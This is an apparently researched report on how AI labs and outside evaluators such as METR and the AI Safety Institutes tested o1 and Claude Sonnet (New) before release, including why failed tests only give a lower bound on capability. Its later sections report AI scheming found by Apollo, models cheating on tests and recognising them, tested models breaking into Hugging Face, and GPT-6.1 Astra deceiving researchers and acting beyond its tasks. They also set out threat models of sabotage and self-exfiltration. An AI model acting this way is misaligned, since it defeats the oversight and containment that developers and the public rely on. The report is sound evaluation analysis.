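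A METR staff member later cautioned against assuming that the 70% of failures classed as "spurious" would all be easy to fix. METR had defined the term broadly, and in its experiments with earlier models, about half of such failures could be fixed with little effort.

Suppose an agent fails half its tasks. If 70% of the failures are spurious and half of those are easy to fix, the easy fixes remove 35% of failures and raise the success rate from 50% to 67.5%, provided the agent doesn't then fail for another reason. Fixing every spurious failure would raise it to 85%.

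These gains can be large when measured in human time. The invented agent with a 32-minute time horizon succeeds on half of the tasks of that length. Raising that success rate to 67.5% adds 0.73 to the log-odds. If the agent gains the same amount at every task length, its horizon grows by a factor of 2^0.73, to about 53 minutes. Fixing every spurious failure would raise the horizon to about 106 minutes, more than three times the original.

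### Why a failure proves so little

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may only have been given a poor prompt or tool. Evaluators can't try every prompt and tool, so they have to argue for an upper bound indirectly, by claiming that they tried at least as hard as anyone will after the release and the model still failed.

METR could not make that argument because it had six days with o1-preview, while the public would have months. According to the METR staff member, outside developers substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release with scaffolds such as AIDE, which tries out and revises many versions of a program.

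The developers' own tests include similar cases. When Anthropic tested whether Sonnet (New) could operate a computer through its screen, the model completed 14.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, and 22% with a better prompt and a limit of 50. OpenAI gave o1 and the older o1-preview the same hacking puzzles from college competitions, and o1 solved 13% while o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, so o1's lower score is poor evidence that it was worse at hacking.

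Evaluators can learn more from a model's failures if they have an advantage over ordinary users. One advantage is access to a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If that version fails, a refusal is an unlikely explanation. Another is permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. METR could have fine-tuned the o1 checkpoint on runs that used the tools correctly. If the agent had then stopped making tool errors but still failed the same tasks, a lack of ability would have been a much better explanation, and a user who could only write prompts would have been unlikely to do better.

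OpenAI had let experts use models without refusal training in some of its own biology tests. Evaluators rarely get such a large advantage before a release, for practical and economic reasons.

### How the developers rated the risk

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI rates risk as low, medium, high or critical. It may release a model only if the model's risk is medium or below once safeguards are in place. Its Safety Advisory Group rated both o1-preview and o1 "low" for model autonomy. Both models' overall rating was medium because of the risks from persuasion and from chemical, biological and similar weapons.

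The group based these ratings on OpenAI's own tests. For those tests, the company could retrain its models as well as change the scaffold. Even so, OpenAI called the tests "a lower bound for potential risks". It wrote that further fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers had seen.

That caveat is awkward because a "low" rating implies that a model cannot do certain things, which a lower bound can't establish. OpenAI had to judge that any hidden ability was too small to matter. That was plausible in 2024, because the checkpoint's two-hour result would have had to quadruple to reach a full working day, and Barnes was fairly relaxed about models below that level. But the invented agent more than tripled its horizon through repairs alone, so a factor of four is not a large margin.

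Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards and security at each higher level. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet (New) did not need ASL-3 safeguards in any area. For autonomy, it tested software engineering skills, such as submitting a change to a program that passes a set of tests. It treated these skills as a precursor, reasoning that a model without them was unlikely to be dangerous acting on its own.

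The new Sonnet was clearly better at such work than the old one. It solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, compared with the old model's 33.4%, and Anthropic expected that dedicated scaffolding and prompting could raise the score further. In the model card addendum, Anthropic did not state what score would have required ASL-3 safeguards or include any of METR's results, so outsiders could not tell in October how close the model had come to requiring those safeguards.

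### What the government institutes found

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested both models on software and AI development. The US institute used machine-learning problems, such as training a program to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs. It scored results on a scale where 0% is a simple baseline and 100% is the best human result. The UK institute measured how often an agent completed software tasks.

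| Model and test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet (New), US machine learning | 57% | 46%, Sonnet (Old) |
| Sonnet (New), UK software | 66% | 64%, Sonnet (Old) |
| o1, US machine learning | 48% | 49%, o1-preview and Sonnet (New) |
| o1, UK software | 50% | 67%, Sonnet (New) |

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that Sonnet (New)'s lead on the US problems was not statistically significant. The UK results are also not an independent check on METR, since just over half of the UK task families and most of the human times came from METR.

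The o1 results resemble METR's results with the basic scaffold, where o1 did not beat Claude. In their December report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described problems with the model's tool calls and output formats. They adapted their agents to these problems, but warned that a version of o1 with better training in tool use might score higher on many tests. METR's trouble with the checkpoint therefore probably did not come only from its own scaffold.

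As on RE-Bench, the results depended on how many attempts each model got. When the US institute kept the best of ten attempts, o1's score rose from 48% to 81% and Sonnet (New)'s from 49% to 73%. This put o1 ahead, but the gap was within the margin of error.

Such scores are also unstable. Sonnet (Old) averaged 44% on eight US problems in the first report and 30% on the same problems in the second, after the institute had changed the agent's instructions for submitting work and raised its message limit from 60 to 100. Chance probably played a part too, because the score on one problem, speeding up a language model, fell from 47% to 3%.

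### How readers responded

After METR published its o1-preview results, one reader in an online discussion asked why the work should take longer than plugging the model into an existing framework. Others answered that evaluators need time to find and fix spurious failures, and that a new kind of model may need new methods. One worried that warnings would then come too late, because a model that crosses a dangerous threshold may already be public by the time evaluators have learned how to test it properly. Another reader wanted the law to guarantee a long enough testing period, with results going to officials who could block a release. Such a law would have helped METR in September 2024, but the period is hard to set in advance because the time needed depends on how unfamiliar the model is.

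Zvi Mowshowitz had a different complaint about the o1 system card. He argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had largely tested one model and released another. The "o1" in the card often did worse than o1-preview. Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts about the company's work, explained that OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon said the released model was better and advised people to try it and "mostly ignore evaluations and such".

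Mowshowitz was not reassured, because the tests were meant to establish whether the released model was dangerous, and that model now appeared more capable than the one OpenAI had tested. In the card, OpenAI had described the tested model as "near-final" and warned that the released version's scores might differ. This partly answers the charge that OpenAI hid the difference, but it doesn't show that the test results apply to the released model.

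Mowshowitz found METR's part of the card "rather scary". He assumed that METR had tested the full o1, thought the tool problems would be very easy to fix, and guessed that o1 might soon match people given four hours or more. METR staff corrected him on the version and on how easy the fixes would be, but broadly agreed that such problems would lead evaluators to underestimate new models. One of them expected o1 to improve after release about as much as o1-preview had. METR's later figures for o1 came from different tasks and a different method, so the four-hour guess was never cleanly tested.

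Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o1 sometimes schemed, covertly pursuing goals its developers or users did not share. According to OpenAI, Apollo still thought a catastrophe unlikely, because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent. But Apollo had not designed its tests to measure this, so its conclusion depended on an upper limit to the model's abilities, which METR could not set.

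A forum commenter, writing about AI tests in general, argued that weak elicitation matters less than it seems because the tests leave out the long memory and on-the-job learning that real work requires. Even a perfect score, on this view, would be little evidence of usefulness. This argument is a good reason to doubt that a high-scoring agent could survive on its own for months. It is less persuasive for AI research inside a company, where staff can divide the work into short, well-defined problems.

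Someone who had built a task for METR's suite later questioned whether measuring general ability reduces risk. The critic argued that companies and investors gain more from the results than the public does, and pointed out that in January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia had used METR's time-horizon trend to make the case for long-running agents. But the critic conceded that governments learn from the same evidence. Someone replied that computing power and research drive progress, whether or not anyone measures it.

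### Danger before release

On 17 January 2025, two weeks before its report on o1 and Sonnet (New), METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argues against relying on tests of this kind. It contrasts AI models with products such as cars and toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it in secret, and agents doing internal work may pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying themselves to outside computers. METR therefore compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strict security long before anyone uses the results.

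Theft is the hardest of these dangers to reverse. A company can stop selling a model or using it internally, but thieves can still take the weights as long as the weights exist. Thieves can also spend as long as they like fine-tuning a stolen model, so an upper limit on its capabilities that holds for ordinary users may be too low for them.

METR considered testing models before release likely necessary, because it can prevent harm by outside users, but insufficient. It also wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, and to improve security, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. METR said its own past testing had also come too late to address dangers that arise before release. It had received o1-preview nine days before the model's release, when OpenAI's staff could presumably already use it.

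Events in 2026 supported much of this argument. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for safety broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes the attack as autonomous. Withholding the models from the public could not have prevented it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that release was no longer the important barrier, because a smart model with bad goals would do harm during training or internal tests.

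The break-in also showed that following METR's advice to test models earlier brings the danger forward too, unless the test environment contains it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than the box's builders.

Evaluators were also short of time and money. Some told Axios that they now got days with a model instead of weeks, and researchers often shared a single connection with a usage cap. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Chan attributed the short testing periods and limited access to the voluntary nature of the arrangement, since evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies that grant them access. Models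 had also become more likely to cheat and to recognise tests, which gives evaluators another reason to think that a model may be capable of a task it fails.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case for testing before release. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

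Testing before release can evidently keep a model from the public. But OpenAI rejected Astra because of how it behaved, whereas METR's 2024 evaluations measured what models could do. The reported misconduct had also already happened inside the company, and even if the model is never released, its weights could still be stolen while OpenAI keeps them.

METR has since moved its work inside the companies, and in 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).
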